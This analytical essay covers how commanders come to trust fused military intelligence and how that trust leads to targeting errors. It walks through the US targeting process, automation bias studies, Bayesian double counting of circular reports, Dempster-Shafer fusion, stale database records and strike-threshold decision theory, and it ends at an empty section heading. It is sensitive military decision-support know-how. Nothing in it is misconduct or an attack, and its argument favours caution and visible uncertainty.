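# Commanders' Trust in Fused Military Intelligence and Its Effect on Targeting Errors

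## How fused intelligence reaches a commander, and what it means to trust it

Armed forces choose what to attack using intelligence from many sources, such as satellite and drone images, intercepted calls and messages, radar, maps, old files, and people who report what they have seen. Data fusion combines reports from several of these sources into one estimate of what is where. The user receives a fused output, which may be a symbol on a map, a database entry, or a proposal to strike a particular building. Analysts long did this work by hand and still do much of it, but software now does a growing share. One example is the Maven Smart System, which gives American commanders a single display in place of eight or nine separate systems, as Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Such programs are called decision-support systems because they inform or recommend, and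 a person decides.

The commander has usually not seen the reports behind the fused intelligence and could not read them all in the time available, so the decision rests partly on trust. Too much trust can lead to a targeting error, which is an attack on a person or object that the attacker wrongly takes for the intended lawful target. A commander who trusts the intelligence too little can dismiss a correct warning and rely on a worse guess.

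### From the first report to the strike

The United States describes its targeting procedure in some detail, mainly in two documents from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which is the military's doctrine for choosing targets, and the longer *Target Development Standards* (2016). Other countries use different procedures, and American commands may tailor parts of theirs. The steps are easier to follow with an invented example, in which a militia may be storing rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town.

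Collection comes first. A satellite image shows lorries at the loading bay, an intercept places a militia officer's phone in the area, and an informant tells a handler that there are rockets inside. Specialists receive these reports; in the American system, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handles images and the National Security Agency handles intercepts. They see the original material and know its faults: the image was taken at dusk, the phone's position is accurate only to within a few hundred metres, and the informant is repeating what a cousin said. They may also have a sense of source reliability, meaning how often a source's reports turn out to be true.

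An intelligence producer then enters the warehouse in a national database, with an identification number, coordinates and a code for its function. In the 2016 standards this is the Modernized Integrated Database, which holds finished intelligence, meaning material analysts have already interpreted. Only the producer responsible for a facility's record can change it, so anyone else who notices a mistake has to file a request. A later reader sees the building's function, "weapons storage", and a list of sources, but much of what the specialists knew about the dusk and the cousin may well have been lost by then.

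Fusion combines that record with whatever intelligence has come in since. An analyst can do this in a written assessment, or a program can do it continuously, laying live feeds over the database and attaching, say, an 85 percent probability to the warehouse. The resulting map is meant to spare its users from reading the underlying reports, though they may be able to click through to them. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that complex military systems have progressively shielded users from the underlying data, partly by design.

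Next a targeteer, a specialist who prepares targets, nominates the warehouse and assembles an electronic target folder. *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, a Popular Science article, described the folder as the evidence that a building is an insurgent group's weapons cache and not a general store. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the folder to include drone video, tactical reports and other material that the database cannot hold, so that reviewers can return to it. The targeteer therefore handles both original reports and fused output, though much of the folder's data comes straight from the database.

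Intelligence agencies may then vet the folder. The Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the two agencies for images and intercepts vote on whether the description of the target is accurate. Each votes within its own discipline and does not consider whether anyone should attack. They normally have ten working days for a batch of about twenty targets, or 48 hours if a command expedites the request. No later step before the attack has testing the intelligence as its main purpose, yet vetting is optional. Under the 2018 doctrine, a commander asks for it when a target seems at high risk of mischaracterization or may serve civilians as well as fighters, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies vote against the description. According to the 2016 standards, skipping vetting may significantly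 increase the commander's operational risk. Commanders pick out doubtful targets using the same descriptions that vetting would check, so a building that somebody has recorded wrongly but confidently does not look doubtful to them.

Operations staff and lawyers handle legal review, which the doctrine calls validation. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and a designated officer decides whether the target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, and trained specialists estimate collateral damage, meaning the risk to people and objects near the target. These reviewers may be able to open the folder, but they start from its conclusion. If the warehouse is really a clinic and nobody has recorded that, the no-strike list has no entry for it, the lawyer reviews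 an attack on a rocket store, and the damage estimate covers people near the building but not those inside.

The commander approves a prioritized list on which the warehouse is one line. The longer the list, the less of each folder anyone at this level can read, and the more the decision depends on fused output alone. The crew or missile unit receives an aimpoint, a set of coordinates that a certified analyst has measured from imagery. Those coordinates can be exact even if the building is the wrong one. Targets that turn up during current operations (usually the current 24 hours) go through the whole sequence in less time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold these targets to the same general standards but accept that staff may describe them in less detail.

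### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on the system's output. A commander may trust a system but have no time to consult it, or follow one they distrust because nothing else is available. Lee and See say that workload and self-confidence also influence what people do, whatever their level of trust.

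Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual accuracy in the situation at hand. Overtrust is more trust than that accuracy justifies, and distrust is less. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability. A commander who is equally confident in a symbol with a 60 percent chance of being right and one with a 95 percent chance has poor resolution. Their other measure, specificity, is whether trust is tied to a particular function at a particular time. It matters because the same program may be good at finding tanks in open desert and poor at telling a clinic from a barracks.

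The output itself can also be called "calibrated" when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of every 100 buildings marked as 90 percent likely to be weapons stores, about 90 are. Calibrated output doesn't guarantee calibrated trust among the people using it, as some invented figures show.

| Stated probability | Correct in 100 cases | What the commander does | Output | Trust |
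|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | Treats it as certain and skips further checks | Calibrated | Too high |
| 90% | 90 | Sets it aside for a personal hunch | Calibrated | Too low |
| 90% | 60 | Treats it as 60%, knowing its past results | Not calibrated | Calibrated |
| 90% | 60 | Takes the 90% at face value | Not calibrated | Too high |

A commander needs a record of a system's past results to correct for its overconfidence, and such a record is hard to get in targeting.

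Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing it. They trace disuse most often to false alarms. They also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people left doing it. Lee and See give the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. Its crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of disuse, they describe how some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

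Writers on military software mostly use two related terms, automation bias and algorithm aversion, which *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) applies to target identification. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it should override one's own judgment. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as striking the warehouse because the map marks it as a rocket store. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it, such as overlooking a school next door because no warning appeared.

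Much of this vocabulary comes from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Eighty students flew a simple simulator and had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that prompted them, but it gave no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments never would. Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, against 0.18 for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gave these rates as 41 percent and 3 percent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, or about 65 percent, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

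In the same experiment, the group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 against 83.68 for the group without it, so removing the aid would have reduced accuracy. The students also underrated the aid, guessing that its prompts were right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94, yet they still followed it against instruments they knew to be perfect. They were undergraduates earning course credit, with nothing at stake, and the numbers do not carry over to officers. But the gap between how reliable they thought the aid was and how they used it is a reason to be wary of any study that only asks commanders how much they trust a system.

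### Three causes of a wrong strike

A wrong strike does not prove that anyone's trust was misplaced. If commanders act only on output rated 95 percent likely to be right, and those ratings are well calibrated, about five strikes in every hundred will still hit something other than the intended target. Analysts have to know what failed before they can learn anything about trust from such a strike, but arguments about these cases often don't distinguish between wrong data, a wrong inference by the machine and a failed human check.

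In a wrong-data error, the reasoning is sound but a premise is false. The militia did keep rockets in the warehouse, but it left two years ago and a flour merchant moved in. The database now holds a stale record, an entry that was once true but that nobody has updated. Klare reports that, in US Central Command's preliminary assessment, American maps did not show that part of a military base had long ago been converted into the school hit at Minab, Iran, in February 2026. To guard against stale records, the 2016 standards have each command with a targeting mission set a cut-off date for the information behind a target, and targets that pass it come off the list. In peacetime planning, however, staff have to revalidate target graphics only every five years, unless another rule or need requires it sooner. A target still within its cut-off date is vetted again only when someone has observed a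 significant change in how the site is used. If nobody notices the flour merchant moving in, nothing prompts another check until the cut-off date.

A program can match a real pattern to the wrong explanation even when every report is true. The lorries do arrive at night and the officer's phone is close by, but only because the building is a bakery and the officer lives across the street. A program can also double count, treating several reports from one origin as independent confirmation. If the informant's cousin is also the voice on an intercepted call, both reports rest on one man's word. Analysts make both mistakes too, but a program can repeat them across a whole target list before anyone notices.

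A human check fails when there is already an earlier fault, evidence of it is within reach, and the person responsible for catching it either doesn't look or discounts what they see. Automation bias is a failure of this kind. If no such evidence was within reach, it is misleading to say the check failed, because the reviewer had no means of catching the error. This is one reason Kahn regards the "human-in-the-loop" as a source of false security, since a reviewer adds little if the screen is all they have. The phrase "human error" also blurs the difference between the original fault and the failed check. It covers both a clerk who never updated a record and an officer who ignored drone footage of children in a yard, although retraining the officer would not correct the record.

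### Decisions that cannot be corrected

A strike cannot be undone, and the people who ordered it may never learn what was in the building. Most other decisions made with software allow for correction. For example, a bank that wrongly blocks a card hears from the customer within hours, and a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained.

American forces assess their strikes, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide this work into battle damage, weapon performance, collateral damage and a recommendation on whether to attack again. All of this largely assumes that the target was identified correctly. An image of the wreckage shows a destroyed building whether it held rockets or flour. Watching the site afterwards does not help much either. If no rockets leave it in the following weeks, assessors may count the strike as a success, but they would see the same result if the building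 had stored only flour.

A lack of feedback probably raises commanders' trust in fused intelligence. According to Parasuraman and Riley, people usually learn to doubt a machine from its false alarms. That can't happen unless someone finds out that the alarms were false. Lee and See group the grounds for trusting automation under performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Without results, commanders can't judge performance. They have only a general explanation of the method and the designers' intentions, neither of which gives an error rate for buildings in this town this month. Sometimes the truth does emerge, because troops reach the site or relatives and journalists publish what they know, but it emerges unevenly, so the known cases are a poor sample from which to judge the rest.

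No single kind of evidence can settle how well commanders' trust matches accuracy. The mathematics of combining doubtful reports can show how much confidence fused output warrants under stated assumptions, but not what a commander will do with it. In experiments, researchers set the right answer and can measure over-reliance directly, but the volunteers' mistakes will not kill anyone. Accident investigators can reconstruct who saw what and when in real attacks, but only in those that went badly enough to be investigated, so their findings cannot show how often such errors occur. Accounts of systems used in war describe the actual pace and habits of the work, but often come from officials, soldiers and companies with reasons to slant them. An opponent who knows which sources are being fused can arrange for them to agree on something false. The record of enemy deception covers this danger,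 which tests with honest data leave out.

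## The mathematics of combining doubtful sources

Several weak reports can together justify a strong conclusion, which is the main reason for fusing them. How strong the conclusion should be depends on whether the reports are independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not make a mistake in another more likely. If they are not independent, a calculation that assumes they are can produce a confident output from very little evidence.

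### Three reports about one warehouse

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 80 percent is 4 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence would turn up if the claim were true than if it were false.

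Suppose the invented warehouse on the edge of town has a 50 percent chance of being military before any reports come in (the prior probability), and three sources then report that it is military. Each source is right 80 percent of the time for both military and civilian buildings. It therefore reports "military" for 80 of every 100 military buildings and 20 of every 100 civilian ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

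If the sources are independent, the odds are 1 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, and the probability is 98.5 percent. The probability is this high because three independent sources that each err one time in five will all mistake the same civilian building for a military one only once in 125 times. But suppose the image analyst read the informant's report before labelling the picture, and the intercepted caller was repeating the informant's story. Then there is only one piece of evidence, the odds are 4 to 1, and the probability is 80 percent. A program that still multiplies by 4 three times counts the same evidence three times and understates the risk of error by a factor of 13.

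Often nobody knows whether the sources share a fault. Suppose there is an even chance that something, such as a wrong map that all three use, has made their answers unrelated to what the building is, and that in that case each source guesses separately. Sound sources would all report "military" for 51.2 percent of military buildings and 0.8 percent of civilian ones, while guessing sources would do so for 12.5 percent of either kind. Averaging the two possibilities gives 31.85 percent for military buildings and 6.65 percent for civilian ones. When all three sources report "military", the odds that they are right are therefore 4.8 to 1, a probability of about 83 percent.

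It is generous to assume that sources make their errors independently. Three sources that use the same bad map will probably give the same wrong answer, so when they agree, they are less likely to be right than three independent sources would be.

| How the three reports are related | Odds | Probability of "military" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| All repeat one original report | 4 to 1 | 80% |
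| Even chance of a fault; faulty sources guess separately | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| Even chance of a fault; faulty sources all give the same random answer | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Even chance of a fault; faulty sources always answer "military" | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

Agreement among sources can be a sign that they share a fault. If faulty sources all give the same random answer, the probability that a building is military is 65 percent after one report of "military" and 67 percent after three, but only 55 percent after ten. Ten sound sources that each err one time in five would rarely all agree, so unanimity among ten is stronger evidence of a common fault than of a military building.

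The result also depends on the starting probability. If only one in twenty buildings like this one is military, three independent reports raise the probability that it is military to 77 percent, while three copies of one report raise it to only 17 percent. An analyst who counted the copies as independent reports would then judge the building to be probably military when it is probably civilian.

Analysts cannot work out a source's likelihood ratio from its record of past success alone. They also need to know how often it raises false alarms, which they seldom find out in targeting. On a list where 80 percent of the buildings are military, a source that calls every building military is right 80 percent of the time, but its reports are worthless because it would say the same of a civilian building.

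### How one report becomes several

Intelligence staffs call this problem circular reporting. *AJP-2.1*, NATO's doctrine on intelligence procedures, warns that many intermediate bodies may retransmit a report from a single source. It tells units not to mix in other units' intelligence before analysts combine all the sources, partly so that reports can be traced back to the collector. An enemy can cause the same problem on purpose by feeding one forgery to several collectors.

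Software also duplicates evidence in ways that are harder to see. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) covers this problem in robots, which also combine data from several sensors. Two data streams can have linked errors because they use the same map or starting assumption, or because one already includes measurements from the other. A program that treats the streams as independent will underestimate its margin of error. In targeting, a building's label in a database might influence how an analyst reads a new image, and that reading might then go back into the database as support for the label.

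Networked systems can count the same evidence many times. *State Estimation* (2026) describes machines that take turns sending each other their estimates, with each treating what it receives as new evidence. Suppose two headquarters have each located the same rocket launcher with a typical error (strictly, a standard deviation) of 120 metres. They take turns sending ten messages in all, and no sensor looks at the launcher again. The first message improves the receiver's estimate if the original sightings were independent. Every later message contains the receiver's own earlier estimate, which the software counts again. By the tenth message, the claimed error is 10 metres, although combining the two original sightings correctly could reduce it only to about 85 metres.

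One remedy is for each system to pass on only what is new to it and not its whole conclusion. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends this where possible, since new measurements are closer to independent than finished estimates are. Where it isn't possible, engineers can use covariance intersection, a method for fusing estimates when nobody knows how closely their errors are linked. If the two estimates have variances (squared typical errors) V₁ and V₂, the method chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates the fused variance V from

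1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

Ordinary fusion adds the inverse variances 1/V₁ and 1/V₂ in full, which is correct only for independent errors. Covariance intersection multiplies them by weights that sum to one, so evidence common to both estimates cannot count twice. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion cuts the variance to one half, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

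Covariance intersection does reduce the stated uncertainty when each estimate is strong where the other is weak. Suppose one sensor locates the launcher to within 10 metres east to west but only 100 metres north to south, and a second sensor does the reverse. With equal weights, the method gives about 14 metres in both directions, which is far better overall than either sensor alone. Ordinary fusion would give just under 10 metres.

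The same idea works for yes-or-no reports. If each of the three warehouse reports counts for a third, the result is 4 to 1, or 80 percent, whether they are copies or not. That is right for copies but far too low for three separate sources, so a commander who needed 95 percent before striking would not attack a real rocket store. The method also accepts each input's stated error, so it does not protect against a report that is less reliable than its author believes.

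Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, regard fusion with no knowledge of the correlation between sources as a mature subject, and fusion with partial knowledge as still under study. Intelligence staffs usually have partial knowledge. They may know that two reports came through the same handler but not how far one influenced the other.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* also advises engineers to keep checking whether a system's actual errors are as small as it predicts, because a persistent mismatch suggests that they have overlooked a link between sources. This check works for tracking a moving launcher, since each new sighting tests the last estimate, but it works badly for judging what a building is used for, since analysts may never get a conclusive second look.

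### Rating sources with letters and numbers

Armed forces recorded doubt about intelligence long before they had fusion software. Under the NATO system, an analyst gives each piece of information a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is B2. The table shows the average probability of truth that American intelligence officers assigned to each label in a 1975 study.

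| Source reliability | Average probability | Information credibility | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: completely credible | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtful | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: cannot be judged | none | 6: cannot be judged | none |

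Individual officers disagreed widely, although the averages look orderly. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 Army captains who were close to finishing an intelligence course. They mostly agreed on how to rank the ratings, but the probabilities they gave for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40 to 80 percent. Suppose three independent "fairly reliable" sources report that the warehouse is military. If each report is 80 percent likely to be right, the combined probability is 98.5 percent. At 40 percent each, every report counts slightly against the claim, and the combined probability falls to 23 percent. Nobody would fuse reports quite so literally, but a program that accepts letter grades has to convert them to numbers, and those may differ from what the analyst had in mind.

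NATO instructs analysts to rate the source (a letter) and the content (a number) separately, so that a good source does not make a doubtful story look better. About three-quarters of Samet's captains expected the two ratings to go together, and 24 of the 37 said they couldn't truly judge them independently. When the ratings conflicted, most followed the number. Lowering the source by two letters had about as much effect on their estimates as lowering the content by one number. Samet also cites an earlier field exercise in which 74 percent of the rated reports were B2, so the ratings gave commanders little help in telling good reports from bad.

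Software that fuses rated reports can also count the same evidence twice. Samet describes the number in a rating as the probability that a reported fact is true given all the other information, so an analyst may give an informant's report a 2 because it fits a satellite image. If a program then combines that 2 with the image, it counts the image twice. In 1975 the label for a 1 was "confirmed by other sources", and Samet asked what should happen if a few sources confirmed each other by repeating the same highly improbable story.

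Mandel, Irwin and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts were less consistent from one occasion to the next when the letter and number clashed, as in A5 or E1. Two larger experiments did not find this effect, and it largely disappeared from the original data when they were scored differently. Samet's captains had given more weight to the number, but the 2023 work found no sign that analysts did. The criticism that the labels are vague has held up best.

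Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that such methods mask subjective judgement and do little to guide it, and they propose flexible guidelines suited to the context. Samet preferred to replace the two ratings with a single probability of truth and keep a separate record of each source's performance. A probability would at least mean the same thing to all readers, but they could not tell from it whether its author had already counted the image.

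### Dempster-Shafer theory and Zadeh's counterexample

A probability of 50 percent can mean that strong evidence points both ways or that there is no evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these two situations by letting a source assign part of its belief to a set of answers without dividing it among them. For example, an image analyst might assign 60 percent to "military" and 40 percent to "military or civilian, I can't tell". Direct support for "military" is then 60 percent, but its upper limit is 100 percent because no evidence counts against it. A commander who saw both figures would know that the gap between them came from ignorance.

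Dempster's rule combines two such sources by multiplying every belief of the first by every belief of the second. Each product goes to the answers the two beliefs have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards these products and scales up the rest to total 100 percent. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out that the rule assumes independent and equally reliable sources. It therefore doesn't prevent double counting. If a report assigns 80 percent to "military" and 20 percent to "can't tell", combining three copies of it raises "military" to 99.2 percent.

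Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, devised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient. The first gives 99 percent to meningitis and 1 percent to a tumour, and the second gives 99 percent to concussion and 1 percent to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their figures for it gives 0.01 percent. The rule discards the other 99.99 percent as conflict and scales the 0.01 percent up to 100, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. The exact figures hardly matter, since *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* uses 90 and 10 percent and gets the same result.

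In targeting, the two doctors could be two image-recognition programs. Both give 1 percent to "empty", but one gives 99 percent to "rocket store" and the other gives 99 percent to "school". The display would show an empty building with complete confidence and leave out the useful information that the programs disagree about whether there are children inside.

Some defenders of the rule blame the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, and if both diagnoses really are impossible, only the tumour is left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the same figures. If each doctor instead allows even 0.1 percent for the other's diagnosis, taking it from the 99, meningitis and concussion come out at about 48 percent each and the tumour at 5. This is a good defence when the sources are doctors, who should know not to call a diagnosis impossible. It is weaker for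 software, which may produce a zero by rounding or because nobody put "school" on its list of answers.

Another defence is to discount each source before combining, by moving some of its belief to "can't tell". If 10 percent of each doctor's belief goes there, meningitis and concussion get about 47 percent each, the tumour gets 1 percent, and 5 percent stays undecided. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting cannot solve every such problem in advance, since both sources may be equally reliable. It also dismisses the advice to check the level of conflict before using the result as trivially true, because there is no theory for deciding beforehand how much conflict is too much.

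Other theorists changed what happens to the conflict. Philippe Smets left out the scaling, so the 99.99 percent conflict remains visible, which may mean that the true answer is not on the list. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* describes Yager's version, which moves the conflict to "unknown", and Dubois and Prade's, which moves most of it to "meningitis or concussion". Haenni argued that the example was misleading and changed the model so that the patient could have more than one of the illnesses at once. *DSmT*, which presents a competing theory of fusion, argues that Haenni solved a different problem, because Zadeh's diagnoses excluded one another.

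The papers cited here that criticise Dempster's rule also recommend replacements for it, and Zadeh's extreme case doesn't show that the rule fails when sources mostly agree. But Smets, Yager, and Dubois and Prade all kept the disagreement visible in the result, which a commander would need. A commander who is told that two sources flatly contradict each other can send someone to look, but one who is told only that the answer is certainly "empty" has no reason to.

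### How quickly records go out of date

Stale records build up in a database that nobody updates. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 percent of sites change use each year, though real rates will vary with the place, the type of building and the course of the war. After one year 97 percent of the records are still correct, and after two years 97 percent of those are. After seven years the proportion still correct is 0.97 to the seventh power, or about 81 percent, which leaves about 19 percent wrong.

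| Age of record | Wrong at 3% a year | Wrong at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 10% |
| 5 years | 14% | 41% |
| 7 years | 19% | 52% |
| 10 years | 26% | 65% |

The imagery behind the strike on the school in Minab was also reportedly seven years old. The five-year row matches the American peacetime limit for revalidating target graphics. The 10 percent column may be closer to wartime conditions, in which armies move into schools and families move into empty barracks.

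If reliability falls 3 percent a year, a seven-year-old record that was perfect when new is about as reliable as one of the warehouse sources that are right 80 percent of the time. Suppose the record lists the warehouse as military, and a new source with 80 percent reliability reports that it is civilian. Allowing for age, the two almost cancel out, and the probability that the building is military is 51 percent. If software ignores age and treats the record as 99 percent reliable, the probability is 96 percent, and the only recent evidence has little effect.

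Copies make this worse, because they all go out of date together. If three databases took their entry for the warehouse from the same survey, all three become wrong when the flour merchant moves in, and comparing them won't reveal the error. A recent photograph may not help either. If it shows the same roof and loading bay as before, and these would look the same with rockets or flour inside, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should leave the odds unchanged. But somebody may record the site as "checked" on the date of the photograph, which would make the old record look new.

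### What a single score hides

Four warehouses could each appear on a commander's screen with a score of about 80 percent, but for different reasons. In each case below, the starting odds are even and each source is right 80 percent of the time.

| What lies behind the score | Odds | Most useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| One report of "military" | 4 to 1 | Find a second, separate source |
| Three reports of "military" that share an origin | 4 to 1, if the program spots the copies | Test the original report |
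| Two independent reports of "military" and one of "civilian" | 4 to 1 | Find out why they disagree |
| A seven-year-old record and nothing since | 4.2 to 1, at 3% change a year | Look at the site again |

All four scores can be perfectly calibrated, and a commander who had to decide at once could reasonably treat them alike. A commander with an hour to spare would want to know which sources were behind each warehouse's score, because a phone call to an informant's handler might settle one case and not help with another. This is a reason for displays to list the sources and their ages next to the score.

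NATO's standard wording has a similar drawback. In its doctrine, "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "highly likely" means above 90 percent, so double counting the warehouse reports would move the building up a category. "High" confidence requires good information from several collection capabilities. An image, an intercept and an informant look like three such capabilities, even when the other two depend on the informant.

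If a language model writes the fused output as a paragraph, its wording conveys confidence in place of a numerical score. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, tested commercially available models on a range of tasks and found that on average they were more confident than their accuracy justified. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, and models that reason before answering gave more finely graded confidence estimates. The study used general tasks rather than summaries of conflicting intelligence, so its results don't give an error rate for that work. Still, reconciling contradictory reports is hard, so models may be overconfident at it too.

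Missing sources are harder to notice than bad ones because the screen doesn't show them. Suppose the score gives an 80 percent chance that the warehouse stores rockets, and the alternative is that it is a clinic. If the building were a clinic, a drone overhead would see patients queuing on 70 percent of days. If it were a rocket store, the drone would mistake something else for a queue on 5 percent of days. If the drone flies and sees no queue, the likelihood ratio in favour of rockets is 95 divided by 30, and the score should rise to 93 percent. If cloud keeps the drone on the ground, the score should stay at 80 percent. A program that records both results as "no civilians observed" will show 93 percent in either case.

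## When it is reasonable to act on the system's answer

Whether to strike depends on both the system's score and how bad each possible mistake would be. A commander may destroy a building that was never a military target or leave alone one that was. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a rule for weighing these mistakes against each other.

### The strike threshold

Let p be the probability that the warehouse is a valid target, W the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of missing a valid target. A strike is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Holding fire is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M. Striking costs less when (1 − p) × W is smaller than p × M, which rearranges to

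p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the threshold for striking is 19/20, or 95 percent. When the software counted the three warehouse reports as independent, it displayed 98.5 percent, which is above the threshold. If the reports were copies, the true figure was 80 percent, which is below it. At 80 percent, the expected harm of striking is 3.8 times the harm of a missed target, while that of holding fire is only 0.8 times, so a commander who relies on the overconfident display makes a much worse choice.

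An overconfident display doesn't always change the decision, as other illustrative ratios show.

| Wrongful strike compared with a missed target | Threshold | Decision at the displayed 98.5% | Decision at the true 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as bad | 67% | Strike | Strike |
| 19 times as bad | 95% | Strike | Hold |
| 100 times as bad | 99% | Hold | Hold |

For this warehouse, the double counting matters at any ratio between 4 and 64. Nobody can say exactly how much worse one mistake is than the other, so it makes sense to try several ratios and see whether the answer changes. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to the decision of whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual order, and evaluates its policies at seven ratios.

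Schmitt and Schauss (2019), two military lawyers, reach nearly the same rule from the law of war. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* proposes that an attack is justified when the value of its desired effect, times the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, times the probability of that harm. The probability of achieving the effect includes the chance that destroying the target will produce the military effect. If the militia has other rockets and the strike has only an even chance of hampering it, M is in effect halved, and the threshold rises from 95 to 97.4 percent. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, because no one can put exact numbers on these values.

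A more basic objection is that some strikes are wrong whatever the balance of harms. If missing a target were four times as bad as a wrongful strike, the threshold would be 20 percent, and the formula would permit an attack on someone who was probably a civilian. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that a soldier must at least reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, whatever the stakes. Above that minimum, the certainty Haque requires varies with the stakes, with extra weight given to the difference between killing and letting die. A reply, *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), sets the minimum at the preponderance of the evidence and argues that adding this extra weight counts the difference twice. Either minimum would rule out the 20 percent strike. Haque's view could also require more than 95 percent certainty, since it requires conclusive reason for the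 targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, except in rare cases.

### The value of waiting

The threshold rule leaves out the option to wait. A commander who holds fire today can often still strike tomorrow, but nobody can undo a strike. Economists have worked out how to value this difference in decisions such as clearing a forest. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that when an act is irreversible and its results are uncertain, delay has a value equal to what the decision-maker gains by learning more first. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that this value is never negative in the basic model, because someone who waits can choose the better act for each way the facts turn out instead of committing to one act for all of them.

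Suppose the probability that the warehouse holds rockets is 96 percent, and that this figure is sound. At 19 to 1, striking now has an expected loss of 0.76 times M, against 0.96 for never striking, so the threshold rule favours the strike. The commander could instead wait a day for the drone, which would report a queue of patients on 70 percent of days at a clinic and 5 percent at a rocket store. The commander would then strike if the drone reports no queue, which raises the probability of rockets to 98.7 percent, and hold if it reports one, which lowers the probability to 63 percent. The expected loss of this plan is about 0.28 times M, a little over a third of the loss from striking at once.

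That calculation assumes the rockets will still be there after the wait. If they might be moved during the day, waiting is still better unless the chance of that exceeds about 53 percent. Waiting is less attractive if the militia might fire them in the meantime, because any deaths they caused would also be irreversible. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, accepts in *The Triage Trap* that machines may have to act faster than people against incoming missiles or drone swarms, but argues that in deliberate strikes, skipping human judgement is far more dangerous than delay. A strike on the warehouse would be deliberate unless there is evidence that a launch is close.

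Waiting is also pointless if nothing the commander could learn would change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer applied this idea to medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Under their rule, doctors withhold treatment below a lower threshold, treat above an upper one, and test first in between. For the warehouse, if a day's delay does no harm, the lower threshold is about 86 percent. Below that, even seeing no queue that day would leave the probability under 95 percent, and the commander needs stronger evidence than one flight can provide. Above 99.6 percent, even seeing a queue would not bring the probability under 95 percent. Any harm from delay narrows the range in which waiting is worthwhile.

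The double-counted reports put the display at 98.5 percent, inside the band, so a commander following this rule would send the drone and call off the strike on seeing a queue. With five copies of the informant's story, the display would read 99.9 percent and the flight would seem to waste a day, but the true probability would still be 80 percent. Double counting can therefore make checking seem unnecessary as well as making the strike seem justified.

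### How much a human check adds

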